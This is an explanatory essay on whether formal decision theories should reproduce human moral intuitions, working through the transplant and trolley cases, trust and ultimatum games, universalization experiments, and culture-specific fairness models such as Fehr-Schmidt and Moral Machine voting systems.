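# Whether formal decision theories should match human moral intuitions, and which intuitions

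## What it means for a decision theory to match an intuition

A decision theory is a set of explicit rules for choosing among the available actions, given an agent's beliefs and values. Economists use decision theories to model how people behave, philosophers use them to work out what rational choice requires, and AI researchers design systems around them. Philosophers also test these theories against intuitions. An intuition is a judgement, made without deriving it from a rule, that a particular action in a described situation is right or wrong. Sometimes the action a theory ranks highest is one that nearly everyone finds plainly wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against the theory.

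### The parts of a decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard framework with a person who is about to take a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Her *acts* are the things she can do: take it or leave it. The *states* are facts outside her control that affect how things turn out, here rain or no rain. The *outcomes* are what she ends up with and cares about for its own sake: dry but encumbered, dry and free, or wet. Each outcome has a probability, which can depend on the act, and a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. A choice rule then turns these numbers into a ranking of acts. The orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

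EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, U(o) is the utility of o, and the sum is over all possible outcomes.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Her utilities are 5 for being dry but encumbered, 10 for dry and free, and 0 for wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If her utilities are instead 4, 8 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The recommendation depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Since nobody observes utilities directly and a modest change in them can reverse the recommendation, anyone who wants a theory to match an intuition has considerable freedom to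 choose utilities that produce the match.

The utilities in the formula need not be selfish. A person can prefer her own death to her child's, and her utilities will reflect that. The philosopher John Broome goes further and reads utilities as measuring what is objectively better, whatever anyone prefers. Effective Altruism Concepts' *acts states and outcomes* explains that moral decisions can have the same structure, with something like the number of lives improved in place of personal gain.

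### The transplant case

The standard example of a clash comes from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985). A surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two a kidney each, and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

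This is a simple decision problem with two acts, and since the transplants always succeed, each act has one certain outcome. If utility is the number of these six people still alive tomorrow, operating scores 5 and refraining scores 1. If the transplants instead succeed with probability p, the expected number of survivors from operating is 5p, so operating still scores higher whenever p is above 0.2.

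The transplant case matters because it divides moral theories. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2024) describes act consequentialists as thinking it is always right to do what results in more people surviving, insofar as that is the greater good. Nonconsequentialists deny that bringing about the greater good is always right, and they cite the transplant case as support.

Thomson's "everybody" is not quite accurate for larger groups. Nye cites figures from John Mikhail, a scholar of moral cognition, in which 92 per cent of a diverse group of subjects called the transplant wrong. In an experiment in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 421 of 508 participants refused the transplant and 87 would have gone ahead. The 87 scored lower on a measure of concern for others (19.9 on average, against 24.5). This could mean that the minority is missing something or that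 feeling drives the majority's answer, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

### Three ways to remove the clash

The most direct repair is to keep the formula and change the utilities. Suppose an outcome loses 10 points for every person the surgeon has killed. Operating now scores 5 − 10 = −5, refraining still scores 1, and the theory matches the intuition. Redescribing outcomes so that a moral theory's verdicts come out as maximizing some value is called consequentializing. But a 10-point penalty is too small if more than eleven patients need organs, because operating then scores higher than refraining.

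An infinite penalty for killing would protect him whatever the number, but it breaks Continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. Continuity implies that a modest gain is worth a small enough chance of a terrible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defends the axiom by pointing out that many people who would refuse any gamble between death and $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Under an infinite penalty, a surgeon could not perform any operation with the slightest risk of killing the patient.

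Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that new utilities alone can make a decision theory match moral intuitions. In the trust game, one player can betray another who has just trusted him with money. The wrong depends on what the other player did earlier, so an analyst cannot set the utilities before solving the game.

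A different repair keeps the utilities and changes the choice rule. The new rule has to take account of the act itself, because a rule that changes only how people treat risk cannot change the result in the transplant case, which contains no risk. For example, weighted utility, one of the alternatives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), gives each outcome an extra weight and divides by the average weight. When an act has only one possible outcome, the weights cancel and the score is just the plain utility.

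Conitzer and colleagues suggest supplying that information by labeling one action at each decision point as the passive one. In their example, a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. The game tree for this choice is perfectly symmetrical, so without the label nothing in it distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. With the label, a rule could require the passive action whenever the active one would kill somebody.

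One can also leave the utilities and the decision rule unchanged and forbid some actions beforehand. The surgeon rules out operating, then maximizes over the remaining options. Philosophers call this a moral constraint, a prohibition on a kind of action, such as killing, that holds even when breaking it would have better results. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists as an open question whether ethics should be a constraint on an agent's actions, a subgoal or its main goal. It describes constraints as suitable for self-driving cars but possibly not robust enough for more powerful systems.

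All three repairs give the right answer in the transplant case, which they were designed to handle, so other cases in Thomson's article test them better. In one, the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients to inherit their money and now repents. If he lets them die, he will have murdered five people, but Thomson thinks he still may not cut up the young man. In another, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one, and Thomson thinks he may. In a third, the trolley's driver faces the same choice, but he will himself have killed the five if he does not turn. Everyone Thomson asked said that he may turn.

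| Case | Count lives | Lose 10 points per killing | Take the passive action if the active one kills | Never kill | Judgement to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | operate | refrain | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| Transplant, poisoned patients | operate | operate | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| Bystander | turn | do not turn | do not turn | do not turn | may turn |
| Driver | turn | turn | do not turn | no option left | may turn |

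The penalty fails in the case of the poisoned patients because the surgeon will have killed five people if he refrains and one if he operates. The passive-action rule fails in the case of the driver, who kills five people by sitting still. A flat ban on killing forbids both of the driver's options. Each repair gets two of the four cases right, the same number as counting lives.

These versions are crude, and better ones exist. Thomson considers whether the rescuer needs the victim. The surgeon could not save anyone if the young man vanished, but the bystander could still save the five if the one workman vanished. A ban on killings where the rescue depends on the victim fits all four rows. But Thomson then changes the case so that the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley would hit them if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs him, and Thomson still thinks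 it is permissible to turn the trolley.

### Cases and principles

The transplant verdict is an intuition about a case. People also have intuitions that certain general principles are correct, and much of decision theory rests on these. One example is transitivity, the principle that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Another is Independence, the principle that a component shared by two gambles should make no difference to which gamble a person prefers.

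The two kinds of intuition can conflict within one person. Independence seems compelling in the abstract, yet many people violate it in particular choices, most famously in the Allais paradox, without seeming irrational. They cannot keep both the principle and the choices as described, and they cannot tell by introspection which to give up.

One advantage of principles is that some of them come with arguments. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but likes A more than C. She will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A. She ends up with A again, but with less money. This kind of argument gives a reason to accept transitivity beyond its seeming true. The reaction to the transplant case more often serves as a premise.

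The reaction still has some value as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition*, philosophers usually treat a conflict between a theory and an intuition about a case as evidence against the theory, though other considerations can defeat that evidence. The entry also distinguishes having an intuition from believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other even to someone who knows they are equal. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may be illusions of this kind. If so, the fact that the transplant still seems wrong even to a convinced act consequentialist is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

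### Morality and self-interest

Some intuitions in this debate concern a person's own interest rather than morality. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000, so anyone who maximizes expected money should buy it. Bernoulli thought a rich man could sensibly buy the ticket and a pauper could not. This intuition led him to conclude that each extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer he gets, and that utility is therefore different from money. He thus repaired the theory by changing the utilities.

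The debate draws on both sorts of intuition because the same formalism covers both sorts of choice. Textbook defences of the axioms tend to use examples about money, holidays and umbrellas. But an axiom accepted on that basis also applies to choices about who lives and who dies, provided that the utilities measure moral value. Someone who finds the result intolerable has a reason to doubt the axiom, even if it looked harmless when only money was at stake.

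Moral intuitions are also harder to fit into the framework than Bernoulli's ticket is. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people judging an act ask whether it is ungrateful, disloyal or a broken promise, and the answers depend on the past. A list of future payoffs omits those answers unless someone adds them.

### Predicting judgements and guiding choices

A theory can match human intuitions for two different purposes. Descriptive decision theory aims to characterize and explain the choices people are disposed to make, while normative decision theory is about the choices they ought to make. Expected utility theory still has wide support as a norm, but researchers no longer generally accept it as an accurate description of behaviour. If people regularly violate the theory, it predicts their behaviour poorly, but whether their choices are mistaken remains an open question.

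The difference is clearest with framing effects, where people consistently give different answers to two descriptions of the same problem. If people approve of a plan when they hear how many it will save, but reject it when they hear how many will die, a system that mirrors or predicts their judgements has to reproduce the switch. Conitzer and colleagues remark that a system that aims at coherent judgements might instead need to avoid it. No system can do both, and a theory that works only from acts, states and outcomes has to give one answer, because those are the same under either description.

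*The trolley problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same issue about a program from 2009. Two computer scientists had written logic that let a computer justify not pushing one person onto the tracks to save five, and they presented this as progress in computing moral decisions. The post's author saw it as a reasoning system crippled by human irrationality. Even if that criticism is right, the program can succeed as a model of what people say, but as a guide to action it is only as good as the judgement it copies.

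A theory meant to predict decisions has to reproduce the judgements of the people under study. If the theory is meant to guide decisions, somebody has to choose its target, the set of judgements that its designers want it to reproduce. Conitzer and colleagues mention several options for a moral AI system, including the values of one particular group and only the values that everyone shares.

Some people would match a decision theory to universal intuitions, those found in nearly all the populations studied. Others would match it to the intuitions of a particular culture, since intuitions can differ greatly between cultures. An essay in Boston Review reports that most Americans think a man should not steal a bus ticket to reach a wedding on time, while 85 per cent of adults in Mysore, India, think he should. Another proposal is to match the choices people stand by after seeing the arguments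 and the conflicts with their other choices, even if those choices seemed wrong at first. Still others reject all of these targets and would judge a decision theory by its principles alone, whatever it implies about cases such as the transplant surgeon and the trolley problem.

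## The case for matching intuitions that nearly everyone shares

Few people think a surgeon may kill a visitor for his organs, whatever else they believe about ethics. One proposal is to build decision theories around judgements like this and leave out the ones people disagree about.

Matching intuitions that nearly everyone shares is appealing partly because it is fair. Anyone who tests a theory against intuitions has to choose which ones to use, and if a committed utilitarian or Kantian chooses them, the test favours one side from the start. A judgement that both accept gives neither an advantage. Starting from principles still requires agreement. In a 1974 passage that Lerner and Leslie (2013) quote, the philosopher Peter Singer considers forgetting our particular moral judgements and starting again from axioms as near to self-evident as possible. Those axioms would persuade other people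 only if they seemed self-evident to them too.

Agreement may also be a sign of accuracy. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that combining many people's moral views could remove idiosyncratic mistakes, making the combined view better than any one person's. But combining views would not remove a mistake that everyone makes.

People are also unlikely to trust a theory that violates intuitions nearly all of them share. Patients would avoid a hospital whose software recommended killing a visitor whenever his organs could save two others, even if the designers had a good argument for it. This reason for matching shared intuitions applies even if some of them are false, so it doesn't show that they are true.

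### Betrayal in the trust game

One widely shared intuition is that it is wrong to betray someone who has just trusted you. In the trust game, an experimenter gives the first player $100, and she can hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples the amount she hands back and gives it to the second player, who can return any part to her. If she hands back $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends up with $125 and he has $75.

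If both players care only about their own money, the second player will keep everything he receives. The first player can foresee this, so she gives him nothing and the game ends with $100 for her and $0 for him. Real players generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that these players are miscalculating, since the game is so simple. They think many people feel it would be wrong for the second player to keep everything.

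Including the first player's money in the second player's utility does not fully capture what people find acceptable, because that also depends on what the other person could have done instead. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Responders accepted a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10 and 0 than when it was 5 and 5. Accepting and rejecting that split had the same monetary results in both versions, so no utility that depends only on those results can explain the difference.

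There is also evidence that people mind being betrayed, apart from the money they lose. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes experiments by the economist Iris Bohnet in which people stated the lowest probability of a good outcome they would accept before taking a gamble. They generally asked for 30 to 40 per cent when chance decided the outcome, and for much better odds when another person did.

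*An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) proposes a different solution concept, or rule for how the players will or should play. The rule is to solve the game in the ordinary way, change the players' preferences based on the solution, and solve it again. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the change, the second player now wants the first to get at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless this would leave him worse off than in that solution.

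The procedure is easiest to follow in a smaller version of the game, in which she hands back $0, $50 or $100 and he returns a multiple of $100. The ordinary solution gives her $100 and him $0. Suppose instead that he wants as much as he can get, provided she ends up with at least $100. If she hands back $50, he has $150 and returns $100, so she ends up with $150 and he has $50. If she hands back everything, he has $300 and returns $100, so she ends up with only $100. She therefore hands back $50.

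In the next round, he wants her to have at least $150 while he keeps at least $50. If she hands back all $100, he now returns $200 and keeps $100. She does better than before, so she hands back everything. Another round changes nothing, so she ends with $200 and he ends with $100. If both were selfish, she would have had $100 and he would have had $0.

This is attractive because nobody has to write "do not betray" into the utilities by hand. The obligation comes from comparing what the first player gets with what she could have had. However, the concept covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened so far. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, had already built reciprocity into a wider class of sequential games and proved that a solution exists in general.

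### "What if everyone did that?"

Unlike betrayal, some actions that people object to harm nobody. Suppose there is a powerful new fishing hook at a lake. If only one person uses it, he catches more fish and everyone else's catch stays the same, but if many people use it, the fish will die out. If he is sure that nobody else will use the hook, using it has the higher expected utility. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) study people who still object because of what would happen if everyone did the same.

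Taken literally, that question would forbid dentistry, since society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. Levine and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Most people have no wish to be dentists, so the freedom does no harm. In their model, n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is the total utility if n people act. The probability that someone judges the action acceptable is:

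P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

τ controls how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgement, and β shifts the judgement in one direction or the other when the utilities are about equal. With τ = 1 and β = 0, the probability is 0.5 if the freedom makes no difference to total utility. It falls to 0.12 if the freedom would reduce total utility by 2 units and rises to 0.88 if it would add 2.

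The experiments used stories that distinguish this model from competing ones. John is one of twenty vacationers at a lake. Up to two people can use a new fishing hook safely, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John has spoken to the others and knows that none of them will use it. In one version, they have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, all nineteen would like to catch more but hold back to protect the lake. John's using the hook would have the same actual consequences in both versions, but 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44 per cent in the second.

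Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants may have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community had a norm against the hook. They told participants that everyone else was sticking to traditional methods, and varied only whether heavy use of the hook could destroy the fish. Approval of John's using it was 51 per cent when it could and 93 per cent when it could not. In another experiment, John had a tour boat and could use an engine oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He did not fish, so he would lose nothing if the fish died, but approval still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the others wanted to use the oil too. People seem to consider the effects on everyone, not just on the person who acts.

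These results are awkward for anyone who wants a theory to match only shared intuitions. In the version where all nineteen others want the hook, only 56 per cent of participants condemn John. In a further experiment, each participant answered for several levels of interest. Only 27 per cent changed their answers as the number of interested people changed, while 55 per cent always approved and 18 per cent never did. These figures exclude the half of the 700 recruits who failed the comprehension questions. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who judged two similar stories, 26 gave the pair of answers the model predicts, 11 gave the reverse, and the rest gave the same answer to both.

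More people accept universalization as a reason than seem to use it. When Levine and colleagues asked why overfishing and similar acts are wrong, 77 per cent of responses endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" and 20 per cent endorsed harm to someone. But the question presented the acts as wrong, so the responses don't show how many people would have condemned them.

The fishing stories also stated exactly what would happen if many people acted. Participants in Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' (2023) study, *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, had to work this out themselves. They watched short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to go straight for it. The game had 39 maps, some with room for everyone and others with a narrow path that would jam. Forty-nine people rated the queue-jumper's action from −50 (completely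 unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). Separately, a program simulated all eight characters heading for the water by the shortest route on each map, and measured how much time they would gain or lose in total.

A statistical model that combined the simulation with four measures of the action's real consequences correlated at 0.89 with the average ratings, compared with 0.84 without the simulation. So universalization improves the predictions, but the actual consequences predict most of the variation without it. When Kwon and colleagues analysed each person separately, universalization helped predict the ratings of 64 per cent, about twice the share in the fishing stories. No participant condemned queue-jumping on every map.

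Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, found something similar with 25 written stories set in a deli, an airport and a queue for a bathroom. They asked 301 people whether it was acceptable to cut in, for example to replace a dropped spoon, and how various people would be affected. Judgments of acceptability most closely tracked ratings of how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in. Awad and colleagues present their work as descriptive rather than normative.

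A designer turning universalization into a choice rule would also have to specify how much simulation the rule requires. Imagining a world without queues means predicting what each person would do when each is also predicting what everyone else will do. *How do People Universalize?* compares several shortcuts people might use, from quick rules of thumb to more exhaustive planning.

### Homo moralis

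The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put a similar idea directly into a utility function. In 2013 they described a kind of agent, Homo moralis, who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what she would get if the other player did the same as her:

utility = (1 − k) · payoff(x, y) + k · payoff(x, x)

Here x is her action, y is the other player's, and k is a number from 0 to 1. She is selfish when k = 0, and when k = 1 she considers only what would happen if both players did x.

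The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

Against a cooperator, Homo moralis gets a utility of 3 from cooperating, because both terms contain the payoff 3. Defecting gives her 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k, so cooperating is at least as good when k is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating gives her 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k and defecting gives her 1, so cooperating is at least as good when k is at least 1/3.

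| Value of k | Best choice against a cooperator | Best choice against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | defect | defect |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | defect | cooperate |
| Above 1/2 | cooperate | cooperate |

In the middle row, with k = 0.4, she defects against someone who cooperates (3.4 versus 3) and cooperates with someone who defects (1.2 versus 1). Most people would think this is backwards. It happens because defecting gains her 2 in money against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral term rewards cooperating equally in both cases. When k is above 1/2, she cooperates even with someone she knows will defect. The formula leaves out gratitude and resentment, which seem to matter a lot in the trust game.

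It also assumes that both players face the same choice. In the trust game they do not, so it is unclear what "the other player does the same" means. One solution is to suppose that she has an even chance of playing either role and to let x specify what she would do in each. But if payoffs are in dollars, money she returns as the second player only moves from one role to the other. This leaves payoff(x, x) unchanged, so she returns nothing for any k below 1. Money she hands back as the first player raises payoff(x, x), because the experimenter triples it. If k is above 1/3, she hands back all $100 even if she expects to get nothing in return. So when k is between 1/3 and 1, she trusts strangers completely as the first player but betrays any stranger who trusts her when she is the second.

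If each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, as Bernoulli suggested, an equal split is better than an unequal one, which gives her some reason to return money. But she would have the same reason if the money had come from somewhere else, so this still does not explain why betrayal is wrong.

### What a more complete theory would need

All of these models work with payoffs, but payoffs alone cannot distinguish killing someone from letting someone die, as the runaway-train example showed. A theory that matches the shared judgement about the transplant therefore needs a language that describes actions as well as their results.

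John Mikhail's moral grammar hypothesis holds that people unconsciously analyse an action into its causes, intentions and effects before they judge it, much as speakers analyse a sentence using rules they cannot state. It also holds that some of the moral rules are innate, as Noam Chomsky proposed for grammar. If the hypothesis is right, there is reason to expect agreement even in populations nobody has studied.

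The distinction between acting and allowing could also be learned. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) discuss experiments in which people learned an unfamiliar rule from an example of one person breaking it by intentionally causing an outcome. Participants inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people make this inference because most of the rules they have already learned prohibit causing an outcome but not allowing it. If so, people who grew up with different rules might not make the same inference, and agreement in the populations studied so far would be weaker evidence about everyone else.

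The language also has to leave out differences that should not matter. Capraro and Perc describe another ultimatum game experiment that labelled the same option either "rejecting the proposer's offer" or "reducing the proposer's payoff". Responders were more willing to turn down offers under the first label, and people rated the option as morally worse under the second. Designers who want to keep this framing effect out of their theory would have to decide which differences in description reflect real differences between actions.

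They would also need a list of morally relevant features. Conitzer and colleagues point to five that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty, authority, and purity. The list is harder to settle in practice. In kidney allocation, a patient's urgency of need and risk of rejecting the organ clearly matter, but it is less clear whether a patient's large past donation to medical research matters.

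Capraro and Perc take a shortcut and add a single term for how right an action seems to the person choosing:

utility of a = value of the money from a + μ · P(a)

P(a) is how strongly the person believes a is the right thing to do, and μ is how much they care about doing it. Capraro and Perc argue that this formula explains behaviour in more games than models based on money or social norms alone. But researchers measure P(a) by asking people, so the formula does not predict the verdict in a new case. Capraro and Perc also say P(a) depends on culture and differs between individuals. Everyone could have a utility function of this form and still agree on very little about what to do.

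Finally, researchers have to check that the intuitions are widely shared. Levine and colleagues recruited adult participants mainly through an online labour platform and child participants on Boston Common. All but one of the people who rated the queue-jumpers for Kwon and colleagues grew up in the United States. Surveys of trolley cases in many countries have found some common patterns and large differences in approval, but these patterns do not show that people everywhere universalize or agree about queues.

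### The in-group objection

If surveys did find that some intuitions are universal, favouring one's own group would probably be among them. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and the boys still tended to give more money to members of their own group. If a decision theory should match whatever intuitions nearly everyone shares, it seemingly should favour some groups over others. Most people who like the proposal would not accept this, so they cannot hold that universality alone makes an intuition worth matching.

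Proponents of matching could reply that people share a tendency to favour their own group without sharing a judgement. A Norwegian who favours Norwegians and a Swede who favours Swedes disagree about whether a Norwegian or a Swedish patient should get a kidney. In the transplant case, by contrast, people from different groups condemn the same action. A theory that matched only the judgements shared by people on all sides would therefore exclude most favouritism. This also fits the argument from trust, since a system that favoured Norwegians would soon lose the trust of Swedes.

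But people would still agree on some kinds of partiality. Most people think a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, even when they are the stranger. Perhaps a theory should match that intuition. A worse case is a society where members of a despised group have come to accept the majority's low opinion of them. Everyone there would agree that the group should be last in line for a kidney, but their agreement would not make it right.

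A theory could also screen out favouritism by universalization, treating it as wrong if people would be worse off overall when everyone felt free to favour their own group. But this uses one intuition to overrule another, and the fishing experiments suggest that only about a third of people reason this way. Counting how many people share each intuition would therefore not justify giving universalization priority.

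People may also favour their own group without thinking that they should. Capraro and Perc report that drawing people's attention to their own view of what is right reduces in-group favouritism on average. That supports matching what people judge to be right over what they do. But the average could fall while many people still favour their group and see nothing wrong with it. And a theory that uses the judgements people make after thinking about what is right has moved some way from matching immediate intuitions toward matching reflective ones.

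A more modest position is that wide agreement counts in favour of an intuition but other evidence can outweigh it. One example of such evidence is an explanation of the intuition's origin that gives no reason to think it is true. In-group favouritism may have such an explanation, but so may the reluctance to kill one person to save five. Anyone who wants to discard the first and keep the second needs a reason that does not depend on how many people share them.

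## The case for matching the intuitions of a particular culture

Nearly everyone agrees that the surgeon may not kill his visitor, but this doesn't settle which of the two patients who need a kidney should get the next available one. One community might favour the younger patient and another the one who has waited longer. A decision theory matched only to universal intuitions gives no recommendation here. Conitzer and colleagues give the further example of lying to protect a family member, which some people think is wrong and others think is required. Someone whose brother asks her for a false alibi still has to decide whether to lie.

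One way to fill these gaps is to use the intuitions of the culture where the decision takes place. The main argument for this is that nobody has a neutral way to fill them. An American designer may be certain that a man should not steal a ticket to reach a wedding, but most adults in Mysore think he should, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. If the designer builds in her own answer, the theory still matches the intuitions of a particular culture, but not the culture of the people who will live with the decisions.

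People also seem to have a claim to be governed by norms they recognize. Suppose a hospital refuses a woman a kidney because someone else has waited longer. If her community ranks patients by waiting time, she can see the point of the rule, check that the hospital applied it correctly and argue for changing it. She couldn't easily do any of this if software from abroad ranked patients by a standard that nobody around her holds.

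This second argument does not depend on relativism, the view that what is right varies with culture. Someone can think there is a correct way to allocate kidneys and still think a community has the right to decide for itself, just as she can think a neighbouring country's taxes are too low without thinking she has the right to set them.

### One formula for different cultures

Researchers can match different cultures' intuitions by keeping a single formula and estimating some of its parameters separately for each culture, rather than writing a new theory each time.

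Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose a formula that suits this purpose. It describes people who dislike unequal shares. With two players, it is:

utility = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own money and y is the other player's. The number a measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and b how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as b, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume b is at least 0 and less than 1. When b is 0.5 and she is ahead, she does not care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player.

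In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers the responder a share s that is less than half. If she accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s and her utility is s − a(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a).

| Aversion to getting less (a) | Smallest share she accepts | Her utility from accepting 30 out of 100 |
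|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 |
| 1/3 | 20% | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | −50 |

Under a theory that set a at 0.5 for one culture and at 2 for another, responders in the first should accept an offer of 30 out of 100 and responders in the second should reject it. The smallest acceptable share rises with a but never reaches 50 per cent, because an equal split gives the responder nothing to object to.

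Real responders differ in this way. Henrich (2000) reports that in industrial societies the most common offer is typically half and that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. He also ran the game, for a sum worth about two days' work, with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and forage in the Peruvian forest. According to Science News' *A Fair Share of the Pie*, they usually offered 15 to 25 per cent and accepted nearly all offers, even those below 15 per cent. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, *a* is at most 0.21 for someone who accepts 15 per cent and above 0.33 for someone who rejects 20 per cent.

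*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the stake across 15 small-scale societies, compared with about 44 per cent in industrial societies. An earlier report, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, attributes a substantial part of the variation to economic life. Groups cooperated more in the games if they were more involved in markets and if cooperation brought greater benefits in their everyday work. If economic life does shape offers, a culture's average offer will change as its economy does, and a theory matched to it will need regular updating.

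For some societies, however, no values of a and b make the formula fit. Among the Aché and the Lamelara, the average offer was more than half. Fehr and Schmidt's proposer never offers more than half, because the responder is certain to accept an equal split, and offering more would cost the proposer money and leave her with less than the responder. A theory that matched the Aché would therefore need a different formula.

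Offers also reveal less about people's values than they seem to. Suppose a proposer with 100 to divide cares only about her own money, and knows that half of responders have an a of 0.5 and half have an a of 2. If she offers 25, she has an even chance of keeping 75, which is worth 37.5 on average. If she offers 40, everyone accepts and she keeps 60. She therefore offers 40, which an observer might easily mistake for generosity. Responses are ambiguous too, because a Machiguenga man who accepts 15 per cent may think the offer is fair, or may resent it but want the money. Researchers who want to match people's judgements have to ask about them as well as watch how people play.

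In some settings, behaviour gives no evidence about a and b. In one market game, nine proposers competed for a single responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. After five or six rounds in each of four countries, competition had driven the winning offer up to practically the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens whatever the players' a and b, because no proposer can prevent an unequal result by offering less. But when people in the same countries played the ordinary ultimatum game, responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected offers significantly more often than responders in Japan and Israel, a difference that the market game alone would not have shown.

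### Systems that learn a group's judgements

Researchers can also collect moral judgements directly and estimate the numbers from those. Much of the early work used the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. Visitors' answers differ between countries.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that each visitor gives a weight to each feature of the potential victims, such as being young, old or a doctor. The utility of an outcome is the total weight of the features of everyone who survives. The probability that the visitor wants the car to swerve is:

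P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(stay) − U(swerve)))

Suppose swerving saves a young person and kills an old one. Someone who gives a weight of 1.5 to being young and 0.5 to being old chooses to swerve with probability 0.73. Swapping the weights lowers the probability to 0.27.

The model also assumes that the weights of people in a group follow a bell curve around the group's average, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The group can be a country, a culture or a region. The model estimates how much members differ and which weights are correlated. People who value infants highly, for example, probably value pregnant women highly too. If someone has answered only a few questions, the model estimates her weights partly from those of her group. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with 99 people from Denmark who each judged 13 scenarios.

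Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to eight of each person's answers and predicting the other five. Its predictions improved as the number of people rose from 4 to 128, but a version that treated each person separately did not improve. The researchers drew these people from the whole website, however, and treated them as a single group. The test therefore shows that other people's answers help to predict someone's judgements, but not that answers from her own country help more than answers from elsewhere.

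Kim and colleagues left open how to turn the weights into decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) had already presented a system that does this, built from 18 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people. The system estimates each person's weights and averages them into a single set. When a car faces a choice, the system picks the option that scores highest on the averaged weights. It does the averaging in advance because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide.

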